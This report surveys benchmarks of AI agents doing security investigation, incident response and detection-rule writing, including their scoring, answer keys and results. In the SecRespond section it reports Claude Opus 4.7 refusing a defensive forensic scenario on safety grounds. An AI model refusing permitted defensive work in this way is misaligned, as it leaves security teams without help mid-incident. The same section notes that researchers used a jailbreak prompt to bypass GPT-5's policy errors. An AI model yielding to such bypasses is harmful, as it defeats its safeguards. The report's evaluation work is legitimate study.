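Replacing identifying details in the logs protects the people in them and makes memorised answers useless. For ExCyTIn-Bench, a language model looked at five sample values from each column and judged whether the column held personal data. Experts reviewed the list, and a program replaced every value consistently across all tables. About 95% of the distinct values were IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Simbian randomised machine names and IP addresses to stop models from relying on memory.

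The accounting firm's answer key comes from the attack script's log. A designer without such a log needs another source. ExCyTIn-Bench derives its answers from alerts, and Simbian derives its own from detection rules.

### Turning alerts into questions

ExCyTIn-Bench's logs come from Alpine Ski House, a fictional company with a real tenant on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft uses the tenant to demonstrate security products and regularly stages attacks on it. The researchers chose eight of these attacks, all modelled on documented intrusions, including a 2021 ransomware campaign and a 2024 takeover of business email accounts. The attacks lasted from 11 minutes to more than five days. For each attack, the researchers kept the logs from an hour before the first event to an hour after the last.

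The logs fill 57 tables covering sign-ins, email, programs, files, network traffic and alerts. The attacks average about 365,000 rows each, but one very long attack accounts for most of the rows. Without it, the average is about 115,000. The researchers also built a continuous 44-day log of 14.3 million rows for testers who don't want to reveal when an attack took place.

Each alert in the logs lists the entities it concerns, such as accounts, machines and IP addresses. The researchers used these lists to build a graph of each attack, with a line joining every alert to each of its entities. Two alerts that concern the same account are connected through that account. An analyst follows the same kind of connection when she starts from one alert, looks up the account it lists and finds another alert about that account.

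A program generates the questions from this graph:

- It picks a starting alert and a target alert.
- From the entities attached to the starting alert, it picks two that lie as far as possible from the target. These become background for the question.
- From the entities attached to the target alert, it picks one that lies as far as possible from the start. This becomes the answer.
- A language model writes a question that gives the background and asks for the answer.
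- The language model also writes a solution that follows the shortest path through the graph.

The researchers first asked a language model to write questions from the full details of an incident. Its questions were generic, and some had no definite answer or could be answered without looking at the logs. With the graph, every question has a known answer that appears in the data. SC Media reports that OpenAI's o1 wrote the questions and answers.

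### One question from graph to answer

One of the published questions starts from an alert about a sign-in from an anonymous IP address, 170.54.121.63, at 11:01:27 on 17 July 2024. The target alert concerns a suspicious inbox rule, which an attacker can use to hide or forward a victim's email. The question gives the address and the time, mentions the inbox rule, and asks for the SID of the account involved, which is the permanent identifier that Windows assigns to an account. The reference solution is to find the user's ID from the sign-in, then use that ID to find the SID.

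GPT-4o needed 15 queries. It listed the tables, guessed a column name that didn't exist, and looked up the right one. Its search for the exact second of the sign-in returned nothing, but a search of the whole day returned the user's ID. It then searched two email tables and found a message, which led it to an alert. The alert's evidence contained an SID, which it submitted.

GPT-4o's answer was correct, but the alert it had found was about a click on a malicious link, and it never looked at the inbox rule. It assumed that the SID was the right one because the SID appeared several times, and this worked because the same account was involved in both events. The researchers rightly present the run as evidence that an agent can reach an answer by more than one route, but an analyst who had to prove who set up the inbox rule would still lack the evidence. A tester who cares about this should require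 the agent to cite the records behind its answer.

### Partial credit and the judge

An agent that gives the right answer scores 1. If the answer is wrong, the scorer works backwards through the solution and gives 0.4 for the last finding before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. In the example, submitting only the user's ID would earn 0.4. Even an agent that reported every intermediate finding would stay below 0.67. (The pseudocode in the first version starts at 1 instead of 0.4, so anyone who copies it literally will give full marks for the last intermediate finding.)

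Only the submitted answer is scored. An agent that found the user's ID but left it out of its answer would get no credit for it, so the score partly depends on how much an agent reports.

GPT-4o judges the answers because many models ignore the required format. It accepts an email address when the answer key has only the user name, and it accepts two candidates if one of them is right. Security experts told the researchers that narrowing the search to two IP addresses would still help an analyst. But accepting two candidates also rewards hedging, so a designer who adopts this rule should cap the number of candidates.

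The researchers checked 163 evaluations by hand, 132 of which contained a submitted answer, and found no mistakes by the judge. The true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, which is small compared with the differences between most of the models.

### Scores on ExCyTIn-Bench

*ExCyTIn-Bench* first appeared in July 2025, and a revised version followed at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The test did not grow between versions, although the number of questions given in the abstract rose from 589 to 7,542. Both numbers were already in the first version, where 7,542 is the most questions the graphs can yield and 589 is the number used to test models. One attack could supply 4,624 questions and another only 16, so the researchers took no more than 100 from each.

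The important change is in the models tested:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 |
| o4-mini | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | about 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.61 |

The best score rose from 0.37 to 0.61 between models released about seven months apart. o4-mini scores about 0.37 in both versions, which suggests that the questions stayed the same and the improvement is real. The public repository also has a newer set of questions written by OpenAI's o3, and scores on that set may not be comparable. *ExCyTIn-Bench* describes it as unlikely that models had seen the questions in training. This was reasonable for the first models, but the paper had been public for about four months when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

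Longer paths through the graph did not clearly make questions harder, although they were meant to. The average score was 0.35 for questions with one link, 0.25 for three, 0.24 for five and 0.33 for seven. The researchers suspect that some of the longest paths have shortcuts missing from the graph. The seven-link average also comes from only 31 of the 589 questions, while 413 questions have three links.

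Part of the score reflects skill with databases, because the models don't receive a description of the tables and have to work out the structure, as GPT-4o did. Across models, the share of successful queries had a correlation of 0.86 with the score. A security team whose product already has the table structure built in would learn less from that part of the result.

Scores for individual attacks need to be read with caution because one of the eight attacks has only 11 questions. GPT-4o scored 0.09 on that attack with one scaffold and 0.82 with another, equivalent to one and nine correct answers.

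### Hunting without a question

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) sets a task much closer to threat hunting. It uses 106 attack procedures recorded on real Windows machines, which cover 86 of the narrower methods that ATT&CK lists under its techniques. A simulator combines the procedures into campaigns, shifts their times and disguises the names. The same settings always produce the same campaign.

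In each episode, the agent receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 records. It queries the database and flags the exact timestamp of every record it considers malicious. It gets no question to answer and no count of the malicious records.

The answer key comes from Sigma, an open format for detection rules with a large public collection. To pass, a model must reach at least 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic, which Chona and colleagues call the minimum for letting a model work unsupervised in a SOC. This threshold sets no limit on false alarms, so an agent that flagged every record would pass.

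Chona and colleagues tested five models on 26 campaigns, which included 105 of the 106 procedures. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. It reached 50% recall on 5 of 13 tactics, while the other four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5) did not reach 50% on any. No run found every malicious event.

In late April 2026, Simbian published results for 11 models. They included open-weight models from Alibaba, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*. All of them failed. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives a limit of 50 queries per hunt, a total of more than 880 runs, and these results:

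| Model | Coverage score | Share of flags found | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not given | 1.44% | $0.19 |

Opus 4.6 found about three times as many flags as Gemini 3 Flash, at about 95 times the price. Black Hat MEA says the agents received a "threat briefing", so they may have had some general context in this run, even if nobody told them where to look.

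### How the same model scores both 4% and 46%

Ambuj Kumar, Simbian's chief executive, who co-wrote the paper, gives the best score as 4.49% in MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* The same article reports "46% success" for Opus 4.6 and a pass mark of 50%, which makes it sound as though the model nearly passed.

The lower figure is the share of all malicious records that the model flagged. In its press release, Simbian describes the 46% as the average share of "attack evidence per MITRE tactic". Averaging by tactic gives a tactic with ten malicious records the same weight as one with a thousand, so a model that does well on the small tactics gets a higher average.

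This probably isn't the whole explanation. Jacobs reports that Opus 4.6 scored 63% on its best tactic, Resource Development, and 25% on Collection, which he presents as a steep drop. If those percentages were shares of records, like the 4.49%, nearly all the malicious records would have to belong to a few tactics that the model missed almost completely. The coverage score more likely counts something larger than a record, such as an attack step for which the model flagged at least one record.

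In the accounting firm's scenario, nine actions leave 40 records. A model that flags four records, each from a different action, has found 10% of the records but 44% of the actions. Those four might satisfy an analyst, who could start investigating from any of them, but the firm would still need the other 36 to establish which files the attacker took. A benchmark should therefore report both percentages and define each one.

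Neither figure shows that Opus 4.6 was close to passing. The pass mark applies to each tactic separately, so a model that averaged 60% would still fail if it scored 25% on one tactic.

### Detection rules as an answer key

The designer can label recorded attacks by running a few hundred rules over them and marking whatever matches, so experts don't need to read thousands of records. However, these labels show what the rules match, which is not quite the same as what the attacker did.

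Suppose the accounting firm had labelled its scenario this way, and the rules matched 25 of the attacker's 40 records along with ten records from the IT contractor's maintenance. The answer key would then have 35 entries. An analyst who reported all 40 of the attacker's records and nothing else would be scored as finding 25 of the 35 entries, or 71%, and raising 15 false alarms.

The choice of rules also changes the answer key. The Swedish dataset *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* uses 586 Sigma rules that its creators chose for their relevance to the scenario, leaving out rules for services it didn't include. This is sensible, but another team might have chosen 400 or 700 rules, and the same model would have scored differently on the same logs.

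Repetition is also a problem. If an attacker's script opens 500 files and a rule matches each of them, the answer key gains 500 entries. A model that flags the first few and reports that the script read the whole folder has understood what happened, but loses almost all the points. This could account for much of the difference between 4% and 46%.

Using rules to grade a hunt is also somewhat circular. Teams hunt for what their rules missed, but this answer key contains only what the rules caught. An ordinary program running the same rules on the database should find almost all the flags, provided the renaming didn't change the fields the rules check. Any benchmark of this kind should include such a program as a baseline.

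Even so, the labels do show that Opus 4.6 missed a lot of activity that known rules would have caught. It scored below 50% on most tactics, even by the measure that gave it 5 out of 13. Sigma's rules are public, and a competent hunter should notice much of the activity they describe. But the labels don't measure how well a model finds activity that no rule covers, and they are a poor basis for saying that it overlooks 96% of an attack.

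ExCyTIn-Bench also depends on detection rules, since its questions come from alerts. An attack step that no Microsoft product detected can't be the answer to any question. Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) note in *CAM-LDS* that most automated log analysis still relies on rules or settings that experts wrote for a particular system. The problem is therefore hard to avoid when nobody kept a record of the attack. A designer can at least estimate the resulting error by having two analysts independently label a few hundred records, half matched by the rules and half unmatched records from the attacked machines. If the analysts often disagree with the answer key, the designer should correct it before testing any model.

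### Query limits and scaffolds

The limit of 50 queries for 100,000 records doesn't explain all the low scores. Black Hat MEA reports that some models treated the investigation as finished and stopped before using all their queries. Jacobs writes that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both scored around 2%, often ended their investigations too early. A higher limit could have helped only in runs that used all 50 queries.

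ExCyTIn-Bench gives more direct evidence on turn limits. o4-mini's score rose from about 0.07 with five turns to 0.37 with 25. Across the models tested, most of the gain came between five and 15 turns, and scores then levelled off. But each question requires only one fact, and finding hundreds of records could take many more turns.

Scaffolds matter more for some models than for others. Simbian used a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. ExCyTIn-Bench compared several scaffolds with a limit of 15 turns. GPT-4o scored 0.26 with basic instructions, 0.35 with three worked examples, and 0.39 when it also received rules distilled from earlier investigations. Moving from the simplest of these scaffolds to the most elaborate raised o3-mini's score only from 0.22 to 0.27.

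GPT-4o scored 0.56 with up to three attempts per question, but that figure is not a fair estimate of its usefulness. The scaffold used the answer key to decide whether to try again, which a real SOC could not do.

A better scaffold, particularly one that stopped models from giving up early, would therefore probably raise scores on Simbian's benchmark, but it is much less certain that models would then pass. Simbian says it has reached 95% accuracy for customers, partly by building such a scaffold, which it calls a harness. The press release doesn't define that accuracy or give the product's score on the benchmark, so the 95% figure can't be compared with the models' scores.

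Simbian sells a security platform built around its own AI agents, so it benefits commercially from a test in which every bare model fails. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the underlying recordings are public, but independent replication would be valuable and none seems to have been published. The test also doesn't seem to have been run on any model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, which was one of the 11 tested and did not beat Opus 4.6. The scores are for models from early 2026 and earlier, run with a basic scaffold.

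Microsoft also has a commercial interest in ExCyTIn-Bench. Microsoft (2025) says its product teams can use the benchmark to compare models and their costs for its own security products, and all the logs come from Microsoft's software. The researchers argue that the same method would work with Google's and Amazon's clouds, since both offer similar graphs and log stores.

### Giving the model a lead

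The sample question about the inbox rule includes an IP address, the exact second of a sign-in, and what the attacker did later, so the model knows from the start that an attack took place. A hunter starts without any of this and also has to decide when to stop.

An earlier benchmark from Simbian suggests that models do better when they have a lead. In 2025 the company tested models on investigating alerts in 100 attack scenarios, and the models completed 61–67% of the tasks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*. These models were older than the ones that later failed at hunting, but the benchmark scored completed tasks rather than records found, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the lead alone.

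The ExCyTIn-Bench researchers removed some of the help while keeping the questions the same. They tested GPT-4o with different parts of the logs, over either the period of one attack or the full 44 days:

| Logs available to GPT-4o | One attack | Full 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |
| Alerts and all other logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| All other logs, no alerts | 0.213 | 0.184 |

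The model did best when it had only the alerts, because the answers come from them and the other logs are a distraction. Removing the alerts lowered its score more than extending the period to 44 days did. The researchers point out that many questions contain a date, which lets the model ignore most of the longer log. Even the hardest version therefore tests investigation and not hunting, and GPT-4o's score of 0.184 doesn't measure how it would do without a question.

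If the accounting firm tests its assistant with guided questions, it should leave out helpful details that a real alert would not contain, such as the mention of the inbox rule. If it also wants the assistant to hunt, it needs to test that separately.

A direct comparison would test the same models on the same attacks with a detailed question, with only the first alert, and with no lead. Each time, the model would have to report the attacker's steps and the records that prove them, and the scorer would use the same answer key. ExCyTIn-Bench's eight attacks could provide the logs, but someone would first have to label the attack steps that raised no alert.

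## Building tasks in incident response and detection writing

Each question in *ExCyTIn-Bench* has one short answer, so a scorer only has to compare the model's answer with the key. Incident response and detection writing call for longer answers, such as a report on what the attacker did, a repair, or a rule that must catch the next attack. Two good analysts would write different reports on the same intrusion, and both could be right. The designer therefore has to list what a good answer must contain, find a way to check each item, and decide how much credit to give an incomplete answer.

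That last decision can make the same model look strong or weak. On Jajodia and colleagues' benchmark, Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of 25 incidents.

### Splitting an investigation into questions

Jajodia and colleagues also ask questions, but about raw evidence instead of a prepared database. Each incident comes with material such as recorded network traffic, a copy of a computer's memory, or a suspicious file. The agent examines it with the command-line tools that forensic analysts use and answers questions one at a time, 229 in total across the 25 incidents.

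The incidents come from three training sites for junior analysts, where the original questions revealed parts of the answers. One asked for "the attacker's two IP addresses", which reveals how many there are. Another asked who had carried out a port scan (a sweep of a machine for open services), and was rewritten to ask whether there is any evidence of a scan and, if so, where it came from. Fourteen security professionals and researchers reviewed examples of the changes and mostly agreed that the changes made the questions more like real investigations. However, a list of questions still suggests what to look for.

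| Model | Average share of questions correct | Incidents with every answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.7% | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 4 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 0 of 25 |

The average incident has about nine questions. If Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an 82% chance of answering each question correctly, independent of the others, it would complete about four incidents. It completed eight, probably because its mistakes cluster in the same incidents. A model that can't extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic also fails the later questions about that PDF. Such dependencies were the main cause of failure for both of the best models. A designer can reduce these later failures by supplying the correct file after a failed question.

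Since solutions to all 25 incidents are public, Jajodia and colleagues also tested some models on newer challenges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of the questions in seven new network incidents, compared with 69% on the benchmark's own network incidents, and GPT-4o answered 37%, compared with 51%. The researchers conclude that memorised answers had little influence, because the models' ranking did not change. But both scores fell, even though the new challenges kept their original, more leading questions. The new challenges may have been harder, but memorisation could also explain part of the drop.

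On the separate set of 135 alerts, the four models tested did well overall. But 41% of those alerts are real attacks, compared with 1% at the accounting firm. False alarms would be a much bigger problem there.

### Freezing a compromised server

Researchers at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published *SecRespond* in July 2026. It gives the agent a disk snapshot, which is a copy of a server's disk taken after an attack, but no questions to answer. The agent has to write up the intrusion, the server's vulnerabilities, its unsafe settings and a repair plan. The agent also keeps a log of its progress.

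The benchmark has ten such servers, eight running Linux and two running Windows. The researchers chose the attacks after analysing 372 cloud servers that real attackers had compromised. Their twelve building stages come down to six steps:

1. Write a blueprint that sets out the server's software, the attack and the skills to test. Security experts check that the attack is plausible.
2. Write the attack scripts and set up a server with a real flaw, either a published vulnerability or a configuration mistake.
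3. Check that the server works and save a clean copy of it.
4. Attack it over the network from another machine. Nobody places malicious files on the disk by hand, so the traces are those that the attack leaves.
5. Confirm that the attack succeeded, then collect the alerts and scan results from the server's security product.
6. Check that the damage can be repaired, and save the compromised disk.

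In one scenario, the server runs Redis, a database program, with no password and full administrator rights. The attacker uses Redis to add a login key to the administrator's account, signs in, and installs a program that mines cryptocurrency, disguising it as part of Redis and forging its file date. The attacker also sets up what security staff call persistence, which is a way to keep access after a restart or a partial clean-up. It consists of three things: a scheduled task, a script that runs at every remote login, and another that runs when the server starts.

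The security product raises only two alerts, one for the attacker's remote connection and one for the traffic it produces. Its scans for vulnerabilities and unsafe settings find nothing, so the agent has to search the disk for all other evidence. Across the benchmark, the researchers aimed for 30–40% of the attacker's actions to raise alerts, which gives the agent a starting point while still testing whether it investigates beyond them.

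As with recorded logs, the attacker can't react, and nobody carries out the repair plan. The benchmark therefore measures whether a plan looks sound to an expert, but doesn't test whether the server would work afterwards.

Some of the disks also contain names that give away the staged attack. The published file listings include a web program named VulnWebApp.java, a log named wmi-fired.log and a file named .privesc_proof (short for proof of privilege escalation, the step from an ordinary account to an administrator's). The instructions for the Windows servers mention login keys labelled as the benchmark's. An agent could find part of the attack by searching for such names, so designers should list the files that differ between the clean and compromised copies and rename anything that only a tester would have written.

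### Turning a report into checkpoints

To score the reports, the researchers listed 52 skills, such as finding a malicious scheduled task or identifying how the attacker got in. Experts then wrote 280 checkpoints, each applying one or more of these skills to a particular server. This lets the benchmark combine results from different attacks, because finding a malicious scheduled task on one server tests the same skill as finding one on another.

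At a checkpoint, a model can earn up to three points for detection: one for reporting the problem, one for citing evidence such as a file path, and one for attributing it correctly. It can earn two more for the repair plan, one if the proposed fix is correct and one if it is complete. A complete fix covers side effects and includes a check that it worked. Some checkpoints have only one of the two parts because, for example, a timeline of the attack has nothing to repair.

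For example, an attacker on another server hid a command in .bashrc, a file that runs whenever the administrator opens a command line. GPT-5.5 earned all three detection points for finding it but averaged only 0.67 out of 2 for its plan. Fifteen of the 23 models scored zero on both parts.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro grade every checkpoint separately, and the benchmark averages their scores. They may give credit only for what the report states. A report that invents a file or vulnerability gets zero for detection, and one that includes a dangerous repair without a warning gets zero for planning. A security expert who graded a sample without seeing the judges' scores differed from them by 0.15 points on average. The benchmark also tests these three models, but the researchers found no judge that noticeably favoured its own model family.

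### What the models missed

None of the 23 models found and planned repairs for everything on any server. All of them scored higher on detection than on planning:

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |
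| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% |

Opus 4.7's lead depends on how the benchmark treats refusals. The model refused every attempt at one scenario on safety grounds. The scenario involved a malicious software package that steals passwords and spreads, and the researchers left it out of the model's average. Counting it as zero would lower Opus 4.7 to 71.1% on detection, eighth among the 23 models, and 59.2% on planning. When GPT-5 hit policy errors, Jajodia and colleagues instead used a jailbreak prompt to get around them. That may be reasonable for measuring ability, but a buyer needs to know how often a model will refuse during an incident.

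The missed checkpoints have several things in common:

- **Silent persistence.** Besides the .bashrc command, models often overlooked altered system libraries and programs that gave ordinary users administrator rights. On one server, only the GPT models found a login key and a login script that the attacker had added.
- **Weaknesses outside the attack.** On the Redis server, one account could run administrator commands without a password. Only two of the 23 models noticed.
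- **The way in.** On one Windows server, an attacker guessed a helpdesk password and then took over a service with weak permissions. Nearly every model found the malicious service that the attacker installed later, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing the password and the permissions.
- **Checks after the repair.** Models rarely planned to confirm that legitimate services would still run. On a server whose attacker had escaped from a container (a sealed-off package of software), they almost never checked that the company's own container would survive the clean-up.

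On the server with the .bashrc command, no model earned any of the three points for finding traces of the program that had guessed the password. When every model fails a checkpoint, the designer should check that the evidence exists. The attacker guessed the password from outside, so it isn't obvious what the program would have left on the server's disk.

The low planning scores may also reflect the instructions. For the eight Linux servers, the agent has to write a structured plan in order of priority, but it isn't told to include the checks and side effects required for the completeness point. The researchers later gave models written guidance from a working incident-response team, including templates for reports and repair plans but none of the answers. GPT-5.4's planning score on the .bashrc server rose from 26% to 83%. The model could evidently write much of what the checkpoints required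 once it had guidance on what a complete plan looked like. Designers who want to test judgement should leave such guidance out, but companies choosing a product should test it with the guidance they would use in practice.

The guidance also raised Opus 4.7's detection score for persistence from 68% to 88%, but it lowered GLM-5.1's score on two servers by 11 and 12 points. The researchers suspect that GLM-5.1 stopped when it reached the end of the listed steps.

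As a baseline, the researchers ran an ordinary commercial scanner on the same disks. It earned 2% of the detection score for persistence, while the models averaged 59%. A server's owner would therefore learn much more about persistence from even an incomplete investigation by a model than from that scanner.

### Counting only finished work

Partial credit shows where a model is weak, but it can hide that the work is unusable. Turing's *Announcing CyberStrike* (2026) describes a later benchmark that gives credit only when an answer passes every automatic check. It has 200 tasks: 120 in defensive engineering, 12 in forensics and incident response, and 68 in attack. Turing sells data and benchmarks for training AI models, so it benefits when a test exposes gaps that more training data might fill.

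GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the defensive engineering tasks, which mostly involve repairing flawed software, with a pass rate of 33%. In a forensic task, the agent may have to produce a timeline, a list of evidence, response steps and detection rules. Claude Opus 5 did best on these, passing 8 of 36 attempts (22%) across 12 tasks with three runs each. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5, and the difference is too small to show which model is better at forensics.

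Turing attributes 97% of the forensic failures to incomplete evidence or reports. Some agents reconstructed most of an incident correctly but left out an event or the matching ATT&CK technique. Missing a login key can make a report useless because it lets the attacker back in, but an analyst can add a missing technique label in a minute. The accounting firm could therefore mark some checkpoints as essential, fail any report that misses one, and give partial credit for the rest.

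### From a threat report to a detection rule

Detection rules are easier to check automatically, because the tester can run them on recorded logs. For *CTI-REALM*, Microsoft researchers chose 37 public threat reports and detection references and staged the attacks on Linux machines, on Azure's cloud services, and on Azure Kubernetes Service, which runs applications in containers. They collected one to three days of logs containing the attacks and harmless activity. Security researchers and detection engineers reviewed the reports and the corresponding rules, according to Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM Transparency Document*.

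The agent gets a short description of the behaviour to detect. It can search the reports, ATT&CK and a library of existing rules, inspect the log tables and try out queries. It then submits a rule in two forms: a Sigma rule and a query in KQL, Microsoft's language for searching logs. The benchmark scores five stages:

| Stage | How the benchmark scores it | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant threat report | GPT-5-Mini judges relevance and reasoning | 12.5% |
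| Name the ATT&CK techniques | Overlap with the answer key | 7.5% |
| Find the right log tables | Overlap with the answer key | 10% |
| Refine the query | At least two queries ran successfully | 5% |
| Submit the rule | F1 score of the query's results, and GPT-5-Mini's rating of the Sigma rule | 65% |

Scores for the separate stages help a developer see where an agent goes wrong, but they can change the ranking. These are results for six of the 16 model configurations:

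| Model | Total | First four stages (maximum 0.35) | Rule (maximum 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.637 | 0.266 | 0.372 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.287 | 0.337 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.278 | 0.310 |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 0.572 | 0.235 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 0.572 | 0.226 | 0.346 |
| o4-mini | 0.360 | 0.167 | 0.193 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote equally good rules, so the whole difference between them comes from the earlier stages. Sonnet 4.5 is third overall, although both GPT models in the table wrote better rules. For a team that only wants working rules, the last column is the relevant one. The differences are uncertain because each leading model's total has a margin of error of about 0.07.

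Microsoft's announcement of *CTI-REALM* gives a later range of 0.624 to 0.685 for the top three models and mentions a test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The two Opus scores fit that range if Mythos Preview scored 0.685.

The average score across all models was 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on Kubernetes and 0.282 on the cloud tasks. Cloud attacks may be harder to detect because their traces are spread over several logs. All eight cloud tasks are also multi-step attacks that the researchers rated as hard, while many of the Linux tasks involve a single action, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the attack's complexity.

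The benchmark is also a weaker test of reading threat reports than its design suggests. When the researchers took the reports away from five models, total scores fell by 0.08 to 0.15. Most of that loss was automatic, because an agent without reports can't earn the points for finding one. The score for the rule itself fell by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because the task description already specifies what to detect. A designer who wants to test reading should name only the report and let the agent work out which behaviour deserves a rule.

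Written guidance also helped in *CTI-REALM*. One variant adds three files with a suggested order of work, tips on the tools and sample patterns. These files raised GPT-5-Mini's score from 0.371 to 0.432, closing a third of the gap to GPT-5.

### Testing one rule

After its intrusion, the accounting firm wants a rule that would have caught the upload of tax records. Its testers stage 20 uploads with different sizes, hours and storage services, then mix them with 5,000 harmless transfers, including the Friday payroll backup. They try three rules:

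| The rule fires when | Attacks caught (of 20) | Harmless transfers caught (of 5,000) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file server sends over 5 GB to the original attacker's storage service between 2 and 3 a.m. | 4 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Any machine sends over 100 MB to any storage service | 19 | 380 | 5% | 95% | 0.09 |
| A machine sends over 1 GB within an hour to a storage account that it has not used in the past 30 days | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |

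The first rule is too narrow because it describes one night's attack, and an attacker who starts an hour later gets past it. The second is too broad. If the 5,000 transfers represent a month, it raises about 13 false alarms a day, and analysts would soon stop reading them. The third rule misses attackers who send the files in small pieces or use an account the firm already knows, but it raises only four false alarms a month.

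The result depends heavily on how much harmless activity the test contains. With only 50 harmless transfers, the broad rule would wrongly flag about four, and its F1 score would rise to 0.88. The third rule would probably flag none of them and score 0.89. The two rules would then look almost equally good, although the broad rule is unusable.

In an example from *CTI-REALM*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a detection rule that was too broad. The task was to detect attackers who pass commands to "at", a Linux program that runs them later. Claude's query looked for suspicious commands but also matched every other use of "at". It returned ten records and earned an F1 score of 0.35. The answer key covers only commands passed in one way, while Claude also looked for two other variants, so some of the records counted as false alarms may have been useful detections.

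The Sigma version was narrower than the query because it required both the program "at" and a suspicious command. The two versions could raise different alerts, but the benchmark runs only the query. GPT-5-Mini read the Sigma rule and rated it 0.61. A designer who wants to test both versions should run both.

The benchmark is also weak at catching rules that are too narrow, because the agent can test its query on the same logs that determine its score. A query that copies the exact command in the logs could earn full marks but miss an attacker who uses a different command. The paper also describes precision and recall as calculated over the records the query returns, so anyone reusing the method should check that recall counts the attack records the query missed.

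The remedy is to hold back some attacks for scoring. The accounting firm could let the agent develop its rule on ten of the staged uploads, then score it on the other ten and a separate set of harmless transfers. Turing uses altered or unseen logs in some forensic tasks, along with harmless examples that a rule must not match. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger et al., 2025) also uses held-back data to compare rules from Sublime Security's AI agent with rules written by the company's detection team. That comparison is a practical standard for the accounting firm, whose own analysts would otherwise write the rule.

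## Testing a defender against a live attacker

Held-out attacks make a fairer test of a detection rule, but an agent that isolates machines at night has to be tested against a live attacker, because its actions change what the attacker does next. Any of those actions may also interrupt someone's legitimate work.

The second effect has mattered a great deal. In the first controlled contest between language-model agents, defenders patched a flaw in 54% of cases but did so without losing any availability in only 24% of cases. A later and much better-known result, in which AI defenders cut attackers' success to zero, comes from a study that did not score availability.

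### The loop

A live test repeats four steps. The defender receives an observation, such as a new alert, and takes an action. The attacker then makes its next move, and the scorer records what the attacker controls and which services still work. In a simulator, the two sides usually take turns. On real machines they act at the same time, so if the defender spends ten minutes choosing an action, the attacker can keep working during that time.

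At the accounting firm, the alert arrives at 2:10. At 2:14 the agent disables the payroll clerk's account, and the attack script switches to a second stolen account. The agent detects the switch at 2:20 and isolates the file server. The upload planned for 2:35 never starts, but the travelling partner loses access to the tax return he was working on.

Suppose the firm deducts 10 points for each minute of the upload and 1 point for each minute that the file server is down. An agent that does nothing loses 150 points, because the upload takes 15 minutes. An agent that isolates the server at 2:20 and leaves it for the morning shift at 8:00 loses 340. If the agent also disables the second account and reconnects the server at 2:50, it loses only 30. This scoring ranks doing nothing above isolating the server until morning. If the firm would rather lose a night's work than its clients' tax records,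 its penalty for the upload is too low, and it should check for this before it tests any model.

### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Researchers first automated this loop in simulators. Australian defence researchers built CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), which from 2021 was the basis for the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests for automated defenders. Most strong entries used reinforcement learning, which has a program try actions and adjusts it towards those that score higher.

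The second challenge has a network of 13 machines, including office computers, business servers and an operational server that the attacker wants to disrupt. The simulator's state records what access the attacker has to each machine. The defender sees only part of this. Each turn, it learns whether a machine showed signs of a scan or a break-in, and what its own checks have revealed about the attacker's access. It then chooses an action:

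- Analyse searches one machine for malicious files.
- Remove stops the attacker's programs, but fails if the attacker already has administrator rights.
- Restore returns the machine to a clean copy, which removes the attacker and interrupts the users.
- Decoy starts a fake service that the attacker may waste time on.

All the rewards are negative. Each turn, the defender loses 0.1 points for each office computer, and 1 point for each server, on which the attacker has administrator rights. It also loses 10 points whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server, and 1 point whenever it uses Restore. Restoring a business server therefore makes up for the lost point after one turn, while restoring an office computer takes ten turns, unless the attacker would have used that computer to get further into the network.

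That penalty for using Restore was an early, crude version of the availability constraint. The fourth challenge added simulated users and divided the network among five defending agents, which lost points when a user's task failed.

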